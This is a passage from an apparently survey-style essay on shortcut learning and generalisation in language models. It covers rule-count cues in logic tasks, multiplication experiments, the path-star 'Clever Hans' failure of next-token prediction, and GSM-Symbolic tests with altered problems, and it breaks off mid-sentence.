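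### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can never make a provable statement unprovable, but it can make an unprovable one provable. So queries tend to be True more often in problems with more rules, unless someone deliberately prevents it. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was True for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in Label-Priority and in uniform samples, but its strength varied, so a network that had learned it from one sample would make mistakes on another.

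Unlike the annotation artifacts in SNLI, this shortcut feature comes from logic itself, so hiring better writers wouldn't remove it.

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers made a balanced version of Rule-Priority, in which True and False were about equally common for every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the network trained on ordinary Rule-Priority scored 88.3% on the balanced problems and 95.5% on ordinary ones. The researchers say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop, but the balanced problems also seem to be slightly harder, since even a network trained on them scored lower on them (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%). This extra difficulty accounts for less than half of the drop.

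Training on balanced problems also raised accuracy on Label-Priority at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. This closed less than a third of the gap to the 95.5% that the first network scored on its own kind of problem. Either other features account for the rest of the gap, or the network has some other difficulty with deep problems.

The number of facts predicts the answer too, and so does the average length of the rules, since a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. Balancing all of these at once quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a share $p$ of the problems with some property have the same answer. Balancing them means keeping the minority and an equal number from the majority, so only $2(1-p)$ of the problems survive. To end up with as many as before, the program has to generate

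$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers are True, which makes $k$ about 5.5. Among those that also have rules of a certain average length, 97.5% are True and $k$ is 20. If they also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True and $k$ is 55.6. These figures cover a single combination of values, and others may be more lopsided. Nobody could list every such feature in advance either.

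### Did the networks learn no rule, or an approximate one?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, but the cross-tests prove only that it had not learned forward chaining exactly. Exact forward chaining works however often each kind of problem comes up, but a network that had learned to do two or three rounds of it and then guess from the statistics would fail the same tests.

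The network trained on Rule-Priority fits that description fairly well. On Label-Priority problems it scored 99.3% at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, and its accuracy fell steadily at greater depths. It is very unlikely to have reached 99.3% on unfamiliar problems by counting rules.

Running out of steps doesn't explain how the network trained on Label-Priority performed. On Rule-Priority problems it scored only 66.9% at depth 1, where applying one rule is enough, and it did better at depth 6 than at depth 2. A procedure that runs out of steps shouldn't improve on longer problems. But the depth-1 figure isn't very reliable. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment with the same settings in *Reasoning in Transformers* and got 92.5%. Their network trained on Rule-Priority scored 50.0% on Label-Priority at depth 6, where the original had scored 57.3%, and balancing raised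 this to 57.2%. The overall pattern held up, but differences of a few points between single training runs don't mean much.

A network can also learn a definite rule that is right for every example it has seen but wrong elsewhere. Suppose the right answer is the product of two inputs, each of which is 1 or −1, and the second input is 1 in all the training examples. A network that simply copies the first input will get every training example right, but it will be wrong whenever the second input is −1. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) reports that transformers trained on only part of a logical task tend to settle on simpler rules of this kind. Zhang and colleagues' two methods can each produce any problem, but some kinds are so rare that a sample of 560,000 may contain hardly any.

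Accuracy on a second distribution can't distinguish between these possibilities. Enström and colleagues made more progress by changing what the network had to produce. They used BART, a transformer about the size of BERT that can generate text. In one version, BART wrote a whole proof before giving the answer. This didn't remove the shortcut. When trained on Rule-Priority, this version averaged 75.2% on Label-Priority, below the 84.7% of a plain BERT classifier. It also scored only 84.5% on new Rule-Priority problems.

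In the other version, the network only had to name one rule that currently applied. A conventional program checked the rule, added its conclusion to the facts and gave the updated problem back to the network. These networks averaged more than 99.8% on every kind of problem, whichever kind they had trained on. Their most common mistake was to misquote a rule, for example by writing "courageous" instead of "fearless".

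The program handled a large part of the task by keeping track of everything proved so far. But the result shows that a transformer can learn a single step of forward chaining well enough to use it on a different distribution. The number of rules doesn't help the model choose which one to apply, so training this way gives it much less opportunity to learn the shortcut.

### Faith and Fate

BERT was already an old model in 2022. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, asked a similar question about GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, using three tasks that require many steps:

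- multiplying two numbers;
- Einstein's puzzle, which gives clues about a row of houses and asks who lives in each one, what pet they own and so on;
- choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without choosing two neighbours.

They described each solution as a *computation graph*, in which every value is a point and arrows lead to it from the values used to calculate it. For 7 × 49, 7 × 9 = 63 gives a final digit of 3 and a carry of 6. Adding the carry to 7 × 4 = 28 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The graph's depth is the longest chain of calculations from the inputs to a result. Multiplying longer numbers produces deeper and wider graphs.

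Without further training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. To test whether this was only because its training text contained few such problems, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, up to three digits by three or four digits by two, and on 142,000 number lists and 41,000 puzzles for the other tasks. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones.

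Training it on worked solutions gave the same pattern, with complete failure on larger problems. The researchers also kept training on multiplication long after accuracy had levelled off, because some networks suddenly begin to generalise at that stage (*grokking*). They spent $90,000 on this and saw no improvement.

### Matching familiar pieces

Dziri and colleagues propose that the models match pieces of a problem to calculations from their training data and join the results, instead of applying a general method. They give several kinds of evidence for this, some stronger than others.

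They first measured how much some of a problem's digits reveal about a digit of the answer, with a quantity called relative information gain:

$$\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer's digit and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty left once the digits $X$ are known. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their product, which gives a value of 1. The first digits give 0.79 for the first digit of the product. The models often got these outer digits right when the whole answer was wrong. This shows that they could produce part of an answer without the full calculation. However, finding the last digit of the product from the last digits of the two numbers isn't a shortcut, because it works for every multiplication.

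The researchers then counted how often the calculations in a model's solution had appeared in its training data. Calculations from correct solutions had appeared much more often than those from wrong ones. This is the main evidence for matching, but it has two weaknesses. First, the paper counts the steps as the model wrote them. The training solutions contain no mistakes, so a calculation with a mistake can't match any of them, and wrong solutions would get a lower count whatever method the model used. Second, a model that had learned multiplication imperfectly would probably also do best on the calculations it had practised most. A stronger test would remove chosen calculations from the training data and see whether the model then failed on problems that needed them.

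After training on worked solutions to multiplications of up to three digits by two, GPT-3 answered some four-digit by two-digit multiplications correctly, but 82.3% of those correct answers followed at least one mistake in the working. In those cases, the model can't have reached the answer just by carrying out the steps it wrote.

*Faith and Fate* also argues mathematically that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows. If a model gets each step wrong independently with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that all $n$ steps are correct is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-step solution is correct about 37% of the time. If the model recovers a correct value after a mistake with probability $c$, its accuracy on very long problems is at most $c/(c+\epsilon)$.

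The argument is correct, but it also applies to a person who knows how to multiply and makes occasional slips. Reducing the error rate to 0.01% would raise the chance of getting all 100 steps right to 99%. Falling accuracy on longer problems is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the right method. The sudden failure just outside the trained sizes is better evidence, because one more digit doesn't add enough steps to explain the failure.

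### Multiplication after 2023

The paper suggested that transformers might have an inherent limit on tasks like these, and that writing out the steps could not overcome it. Later experiments on multiplication put this in doubt. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million weights, in three ways: on answers alone, on answers with written steps, and on answers with written steps that they removed a few at a time until only the answers were left. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 five solved examples and no extra training.

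| Model | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, answers only | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, written steps | 77% | 44% | 0% |

The model can't have produced these results by matching large pieces of the calculation to its training examples. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a single digit is one part of a nine-by-nine multiplication, and there are about eight billion such products. The 808,000 training examples contained fewer than one in a thousand of them. The model must have combined much smaller pieces, as people do when they multiply by hand. But Deng and colleagues trained and tested separately on each size, so they didn't test whether the method works on numbers longer than those in training, where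 GPT-3 had failed.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied why training on answers alone works so badly. A two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy on four-digit multiplication when they gradually removed the written steps during training, but stayed below 1% when they trained it on answers alone. A 12-layer network trained on answers alone also stayed below 1%.

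Number the digits of the two factors $a_i$ and $b_j$ from the right, starting at 0. Digit $k$ of the answer is

$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10,$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the digit before. The last digit needs one product. The digits in the middle need up to four products and a carry that depends on all the earlier ones. The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the other four.

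Bai and colleagues then also trained the network to predict the running total behind each digit, and it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing written steps. The network had always been able to represent multiplication, but training with the ordinary loss alone could not get it from the easy digits to the full procedure. Zhang and colleagues had found the same gap in BERT between representing a procedure and learning it.

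Training on answers alone doesn't always fail, either. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) describes a 12-layer transformer that multiplies two 15-digit numbers directly after training on suitable data.

### Newer models and longer chains

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) retested Einstein's puzzle on reasoning models, using 1,000 generated puzzles that ranged from two houses with two attributes each to six houses with six. A puzzle counted as solved only if every entry was right. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0% (the best of three attempts) and DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without reasoning training, solved 36.2%. On the largest puzzles, with at least ten billion possible arrangements, o1-preview solved 17.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1.0%.

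The low scores of 2023 were therefore not a fixed limit for language models, and o1 and R1 are now early reasoning models. Their accuracy still fell as the puzzles grew. But nobody outside the companies knows which puzzles these models were trained on, so the results can't show how far they generalise beyond the puzzle sizes in their training data.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports a clearer result from an experiment with controlled training data, though on a task far easier than multiplication or SimpleLogic. A small transformer had to follow a chain of links, with only one link to follow at each step, and write down its steps. It was rewarded only for the final answer. None of its training problems needed more than four steps, but it solved every test problem, including those that needed up to eleven. This depended on the training data containing enough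 problems that need only a few steps.

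## 2023 to 2026: the shortcuts that next-token prediction rewards

In the multiplication experiments, the same network could learn the rule or fail to learn it, depending on what it had to predict during training. Language models do most of their learning with a single objective, next-token prediction. For an answer of $L$ tokens, $r_1$ to $r_L$, that follows a prompt $p$, training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

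$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})\Big].$$

Each term is the log-probability of the token that actually came next. Because of teacher forcing, the earlier tokens $r_1$ to $r_{i-1}$ are always correct.

### What the objective pays for

A model can raise this sum by learning what usually comes next. Suppose one word follows a certain phrase 90% of the time and another follows it 10% of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms) on that token. Giving the words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the average loss to 0.33 nats, the minimum possible.

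Next-token training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in its training text. A model can raise this sum by using any cue in the preceding text that helps predict the next token, even if the cue has nothing to do with why that token is right. The sum also weights every token equally. Suppose a 200-token solution depends on one choice between two methods, after which the rest follows easily. A model that learns to make this choice correctly, instead of guessing at random, lowers its average loss on the solution by only $\ln 2/200$, or about 0.0035 nats per token.

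*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) criticises next-token prediction for mainly fitting local patterns of co-occurrence instead of invariant rules. The criticism makes more sense as a claim about which models training finds in practice. It is too strong as a description of the objective, because the model with the highest possible $J$ gives every token its true probability, which means following a rule wherever one determines the next token.

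### Probable answers and ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tried to predict where language models would fail from their training task, training distribution and architecture. One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Decoding works the same way for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

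Favouring probable text can be sensible for a model that decodes unreliably. If its reading of the letters favours a rare word over a common one by 3 to 1, but the common word is 20 times as frequent in ordinary text, the common word is the better guess by nearly 7 to 1. This policy works well on ordinary messages but badly on unusual ones, whereas exact decoding works on both. The gap is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 was partly guessing from what people usually write, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had learned nothing about the cipher. *Embers of Autoregression* calls it remarkable that a statistical next-word predictor can do rot-13 at all.

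The same researchers tested OpenAI's o1 in a 2024 follow-up. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. However, it was still more accurate when the right answer was probable text. Because o1 was one of the first reasoning models, the result is weak evidence of how large this effect is in 2026.

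### Facts learned in one direction

The objective also trains a model only to predict later text from earlier text. A sentence that gives a person's name and then their achievement therefore trains the model to predict the achievement from the name, but not the name from the achievement.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. The experiment with invented facts is better evidence because the researchers controlled the training text about those facts. The web has far more text about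 Tom Cruise than about his mother, so the direction of the question may not be the only reason for GPT-4's lower score.

The problem affects facts stored in a model's weights. Models can usually answer the reversed question when the sentence is in the prompt. Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that also training on reversed text reduces the problem, as expected, since this adds the missing terms to the sum. The reversal curse isn't really a shortcut, because it involves no misleading cue.

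### Mistakes in writing and failures of learning

Critics of next-token prediction often argue that small errors accumulate over a long text, as in the calculation from *Faith and Fate*. Defenders reply with the chain rule of probability,

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_L\mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(r_i\mid p,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

which means that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, however much planning went into writing them.

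Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that neither the chain-rule argument for next-token prediction nor the accumulating-errors argument against it deals with training. The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. The argument about accumulating errors assumes that training has already found nearly the right probabilities. Such a model has mostly learned the task, and a program that checks its output and backtracks might fix the remaining mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a worse case, in which teacher forcing never teaches the model to predict the next token accurately. No checking program could then recover a good plan from the model, because the model hasn't learned one.

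### The path-star task

Their example is a puzzle about a *path-star graph*, in which several paths lead out from one start node and never meet. The prompt lists all the links in random order, followed by the start and the goal, which is the last node of one of the paths. The model has to write the path from the start to the goal. With three paths, the links might be:

77→3, 31→12, 18→90, 6→59, 31→25, 40→77, 12→6, 31→40, 25→18

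If the start is 31 and the goal is 3, the easiest method is to work backwards. Only 77 leads to 3, only 40 leads to 77, and 31 leads to 40, so the answer is 31, 40, 77, 3.

Under teacher forcing, the model's input includes the 40 when it learns to predict 77, and the 77 when it learns to predict 3. In both cases it only has to find the link that begins at the previous node and copy the node at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, and it doesn't use the goal. It doesn't work for the first step, because three links begin at 31, so the 40 is the only token that the model can't predict without using the goal.

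Learning to predict that token on its own is hard because it takes several lookups in a row, and the prediction doesn't improve until all of them are right. If a network has to find the right one of ten possible operations for each of four lookups, there are 10,000 combinations, and nearly all of them do no better than guessing. If the network had to work out the later nodes from the goal, it could learn one lookup at a time, starting with the node just before the goal. But the cheat quickly brings the loss on those nodes close to zero, so they stop contributing to training. Gradient starvation works in much the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan state a version of this argument as a mathematical proposition with several assumptions, but describe their overall case as empirical and conceptual, without a formal proof.

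### A low loss with mostly wrong answers

Consider a graph with five paths and four nodes to predict on each. A network that has learned the cheat, and is well calibrated about the first node, gives each of the five candidates a probability of 0.2. Its loss is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ on the first node and about zero on the other three, so the mean is

$$\frac{\ln 5 + 0 + 0 + 0}{4}\approx 0.40 \text{ nats}.$$

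When the model is given the correct earlier nodes, it gets 80% of tokens right on average, because it always predicts three of the four correctly and gets the first node right a fifth of the time. When it generates the path itself, it gets only 20% of whole paths right, because a wrong first node puts it on the wrong path. The gap is larger for longer paths. With two paths of 19 nodes each, the same strategy has a mean loss of 0.04 nats and gets 97% of tokens right, but only half of the paths.

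Unlike most shortcuts, this one shows up in an in-distribution test that scores whole answers on new graphs of the same kind. It goes undetected only if the tester supplies the correct prefix and averages the score over tokens.

### What the networks did

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of each kind: GPT-2 Large, which was pretrained on a large body of text; a small transformer without this pretraining; and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large wrote the whole path correctly for new graphs of the same kind.

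| Paths | Nodes to predict | Guessing | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Correct nodes hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 19 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |

After ordinary training, all three networks did about as well as guessing, except on the graphs with 20 paths, where they did worse and struggled to fit even the training examples. To check whether the networks were using the cheat, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. On all but the 20-path graphs, GPT-2 Large then followed that node's path to its end more than 99% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

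Writing the path backwards makes every step a simple lookup, because only one link leads into each node. The near-perfect scores show that the network could learn these lookups by next-token prediction, and that the obstacle was the order of the answer.

For the results in the last column, the researchers replaced the correct nodes that the network normally sees with identical dummy tokens, so it had to work out the whole path from the graph. On the five-path graph, it learned the later nodes first, which suggests it was working back from the goal. This is good evidence that the revealed nodes had caused the failure, but hiding them isn't much of a remedy. The small transformer solved only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba solved none.

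Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node. With five paths, it scored 18.9%, no better than guessing. So the cheat hinders learning of the first node only indirectly, by letting the model predict the later nodes without working out the path, which removes a training signal that could have helped.

### Is it really about planning?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with two million training graphs. A network solved the task in every trial when the links of each path stayed in order and the question came before the graph. But Frydenlund later noticed that this arrangement always puts the right first node a fixed distance before the goal in the list, so a network can find it by counting back.

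Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, has better evidence. Small transformers trained on a constant supply of new graphs still failed at the original task, even on graphs with nine nodes. Several small changes, each made separately, allowed them to learn it while keeping teacher forcing:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct nodes during training;
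- choosing the goal from anywhere along a path, instead of always using its end;
- mixing paths of different lengths;
- training on graphs whose paths branch, then testing on ordinary path-star graphs.

Changing the goal is the clearest example of why these methods work. If the goal is one step from the start, the first node is the goal. Finding the first node takes one lookup if the goal is two steps away, and two lookups if it is three steps away. The network can therefore learn the procedure in stages. The cheat is still available for the later nodes, so it doesn't need to be removed if the training data contains easier versions of the same problem.

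Another experiment suggests that choosing a path isn't the main difficulty. Frydenlund trained networks to begin by listing each path's first node together with its last. This only requires following each path from one end to the other, not choosing between them. The networks learned which nodes were first and which were last but usually couldn't match them up, and they solved the task in only 4 of 80 trials. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a path in a single step, and that the claims about planning are unfounded or at least extremely limited.

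This refutes the idea that teacher forcing can't teach a network to look ahead, but not the narrower finding that the objective can waste most of the information in an answer. None of Frydenlund's methods worked well on larger graphs, which had at most five paths of 15 nodes. Ordinary text probably resembles the modified tasks more than the original one, since it contains both short and long problems of the same kind, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

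*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the path-star task a minimal adversarial example for next-token learning, which seems right. The task's designers built it to make the next-token objective fail, so it can't show how often the objective fails on tasks that weren't designed to cause failure.

### Predicting further ahead

If the trouble is that each prediction needs to look only one token ahead, an obvious remedy is to make the model predict more. In *multi-token prediction*, the model has $k$ output layers, and from the same correct prefix it predicts each of the next $k$ tokens:

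$$\mathcal{L}_k=-\frac{1}{kL}\,\sum_{i=1}^{L}\,\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P^{(j)}_\theta(r_{i+j-1}\mid p, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}).$$

Here $P^{(j)}_\theta$ is the probability from output layer $j$, and the sum leaves out any tokens past the end of the answer. With $k=1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction. With $k=2$, a network at the start of a path-star answer also has to predict the second node without having seen the first, so it can't copy that node from a link.

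In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared next-token and multi-token prediction on graphs with two paths. Networks trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much training data they had, while those trained to predict one extra token reached 100% with 500,000 examples. All the networks generated one token at a time when tested, so the benefit came from training.

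They then replaced the paths with a tree that branches at every step, where copying from the previous node no longer gives the answer. Next-token prediction now improved with more data or a larger network, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of the cheat. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it must help in some other way too. Huang and colleagues proved that, for a simplified two-layer transformer and a very small graph, multi-token prediction leads the network to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backwards.

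The gains on other problems varied a lot. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9% when it predicted seven tokens at a time. In 3-SAT, where it looks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. Each model was trained for a single task, so the results don't measure the benefit for a general language model. Developers do use the method in general models, including DeepSeek-V3.

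Changing the data can have a similar effect. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, kept ordinary next-token prediction but inserted a piece of the later path before the first node in some of the training answers. On graphs with short paths, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even when the model inserted nothing in its own answer. On two longer paths, accuracy stayed near 50% unless the model first wrote its own piece of the later path, which raised the best result to 91%.

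Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, work on the network's internal state instead, training a small extra network to predict the transformer's next state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and next-token prediction are both perfect, the state must be a *belief state*, a summary of the text so far that contains everything useful for predicting the rest. Next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can look back at the earlier text at any step. In a path-star graph, a belief state at the start node would have to determine the whole path, including the first step. The method reaches nearly 100% on this task. The proof assumes perfect predictions, so only experiments can show how close a real network gets to a belief state.

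Diffusion language models are another approach, because they don't have to generate tokens from left to right and could start at the goal. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) tests this on several variants of the path-star task. In one, the model predicts only the first node after the start, so it can't use the later nodes of the answer to store intermediate steps.

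### A sliding puzzle

A failure that looks like a fault in next-token prediction can come from the training distribution instead. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small GPT on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each of the million training examples listed a random starting board in 16 tokens, followed by the moves that a conventional program had used to solve it.

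The network solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it made exactly the same moves as the program. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then chose a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a solved board, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

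Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them will most likely include none. However, every complete training solution passes through a board one move from the end. The network had therefore learned to finish from such positions, but only after a long series of earlier moves. It had apparently not learned to make the same move when a puzzle starts from that position.

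So the network had learned a shortcut. Unlike the path-star failure, this one gives no reason to blame next-token prediction. The network learned the puzzle almost perfectly where it had data, and predicting several moves at once would not have given it more easy starting boards to learn from. The obvious thing to try would be adding such boards to the training data.

### From small networks to large ones

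The largest model Bachmann and Nagarajan tested was GPT-2 Large, from 2019, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Current models may also be able to avoid the failure in ways those networks couldn't. Their training data may include worked examples of path-finding, and a model that writes a chain of thought can trace the path back from the goal before it answers, which turns the hard choice of first node into a series of lookups. Reinforcement learning also avoids the revealed answers, because the model learns from its own output.

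*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides direct evidence that a large language model can plan ahead without writing the plan down. Researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, patterns of activity that stood for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were present. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

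Next-token prediction can reward this kind of planning. A poet usually has the rhyme in mind when starting a line, so a model that has already guessed the rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it. Poems also have lines of many lengths, which may let a model learn in stages, as Frydenlund's networks did.

The couplet shows planning over about one line. Bachmann and Nagarajan were more worried about stories, where a writer may decide on a twist before writing the opening. They suspect, but have not tested, that a model would learn to explain the twist from the earlier chapters, which it can see, and never learn to prepare for it. A chain of thought might help too, but published novels don't include the author's plans, and it is much harder to check whether a plot was worth planning than whether a path reaches its goal.

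## 2023 to 2026: the same problem with changed numbers, names or conditions

Researchers outside the large AI companies can't retrain a commercial language model on data they control, as they could with the small networks that searched graphs. They can still test it on *altered problems*, which are known problems with different numbers, names, wording or conditions. If the model has learned the intended solution, its score should change little when the same method still works.

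In 2023, Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 47 is 82. In base 9, 5 + 7 is one nine and three units, so you write 3 and carry 1, which gives 83. A model that has learned how carrying works needs to change only one number in its procedure, while a model that has mostly learned base-10 sums will tend to answer 82. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites the study as evidence that models can solve familiar problems by pattern-matching that fails when the problem changes.

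A lower score in base 9 doesn't by itself prove that a model doesn't understand addition. Most people who understand addition would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, because they know their base-10 sums by heart.

In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to problems from GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. Ignoring these sentences requires no practice with unfamiliar rules, but adding just one can sharply reduce a model's accuracy.

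### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of altered problems, also starts from GSM8K. The researchers turned 100 of its test questions into templates, with variables in place of names and numbers. Each template has conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring it to be a whole number. The researchers generated 50 versions of every question, giving them 50 sets of 100. They tested 25 models, from Google's small Gemma 2B to OpenAI's o1-preview, and gave each one eight solved examples before every question.

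They also varied the number of clauses. In one question, a phone call costs \$0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and \$0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs \$31. A harder version lowers the price to \$0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the same call costs \$24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills over \$10, which reduces the cost to \$18.

The table gives the accuracy of some of the models. Apart from the first column, the figures are averages over the 50 sets.

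| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
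| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, all but three models did worse on the new versions of the questions, although the researchers write that every model did. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names, which left most models close to their original scores. The researchers suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, and that the models match each question to similar ones they have seen instead of reasoning formally.

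Extra clauses greatly reduced the smaller models' accuracy. Accuracy tended to fall faster with each added clause, which the researchers took as evidence of pattern-matching. This evidence is weak, partly because a clause doesn't always add exactly one step, as they acknowledge. The discount, for example, requires checking the total and then reducing it. Occasional slips would also lower accuracy on longer problems, as with the long calculations in *Faith and Fate*, and o1-preview's accuracy barely fell.

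In a more informative experiment, researchers trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, made from 50 separate templates. The model became slightly better at new questions of that kind but worse at questions with two extra clauses. This result would be expected if the model had adapted to a narrow kind of question, but the experiment tested only one small model.

### The kiwi problem

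For the last column of the table, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so Oliver has

$$44 + 58 + 88 = 190.$$

Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

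Every model did worse on questions like this. Phi-3-mini dropped more than 65 percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. The best model, o1-preview, dropped 17.5 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on questions containing only the information needed to solve them. A model can do well on such questions by finding an operation for every number. This shortcut fails when a number is irrelevant, and here it would produce the answer 185.

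Giving the models solved examples didn't reliably help. In one test, the eight examples were other versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, so a model could have copied the method. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, although some weaker models improved a lot. In another test, the examples were other questions with their own irrelevant clauses, which the solutions ignored. Llama 3 8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

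Some of the questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. One gives today's prices for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The bill is \$291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered \$261.90, which is plainly wrong. Another asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is \$60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered \$39. A reader could reasonably assume that the donation affects the answer. McCoy and colleagues had tested HANS on people, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report no such check, so their study can't show how many of these mistakes people would also make.

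### Could the smaller drops be chance?

The drops caused by irrelevant clauses are mostly too large to be luck. The drops from new names and numbers are mostly under 10 points, and they depend on each model's score on just 100 original questions. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is

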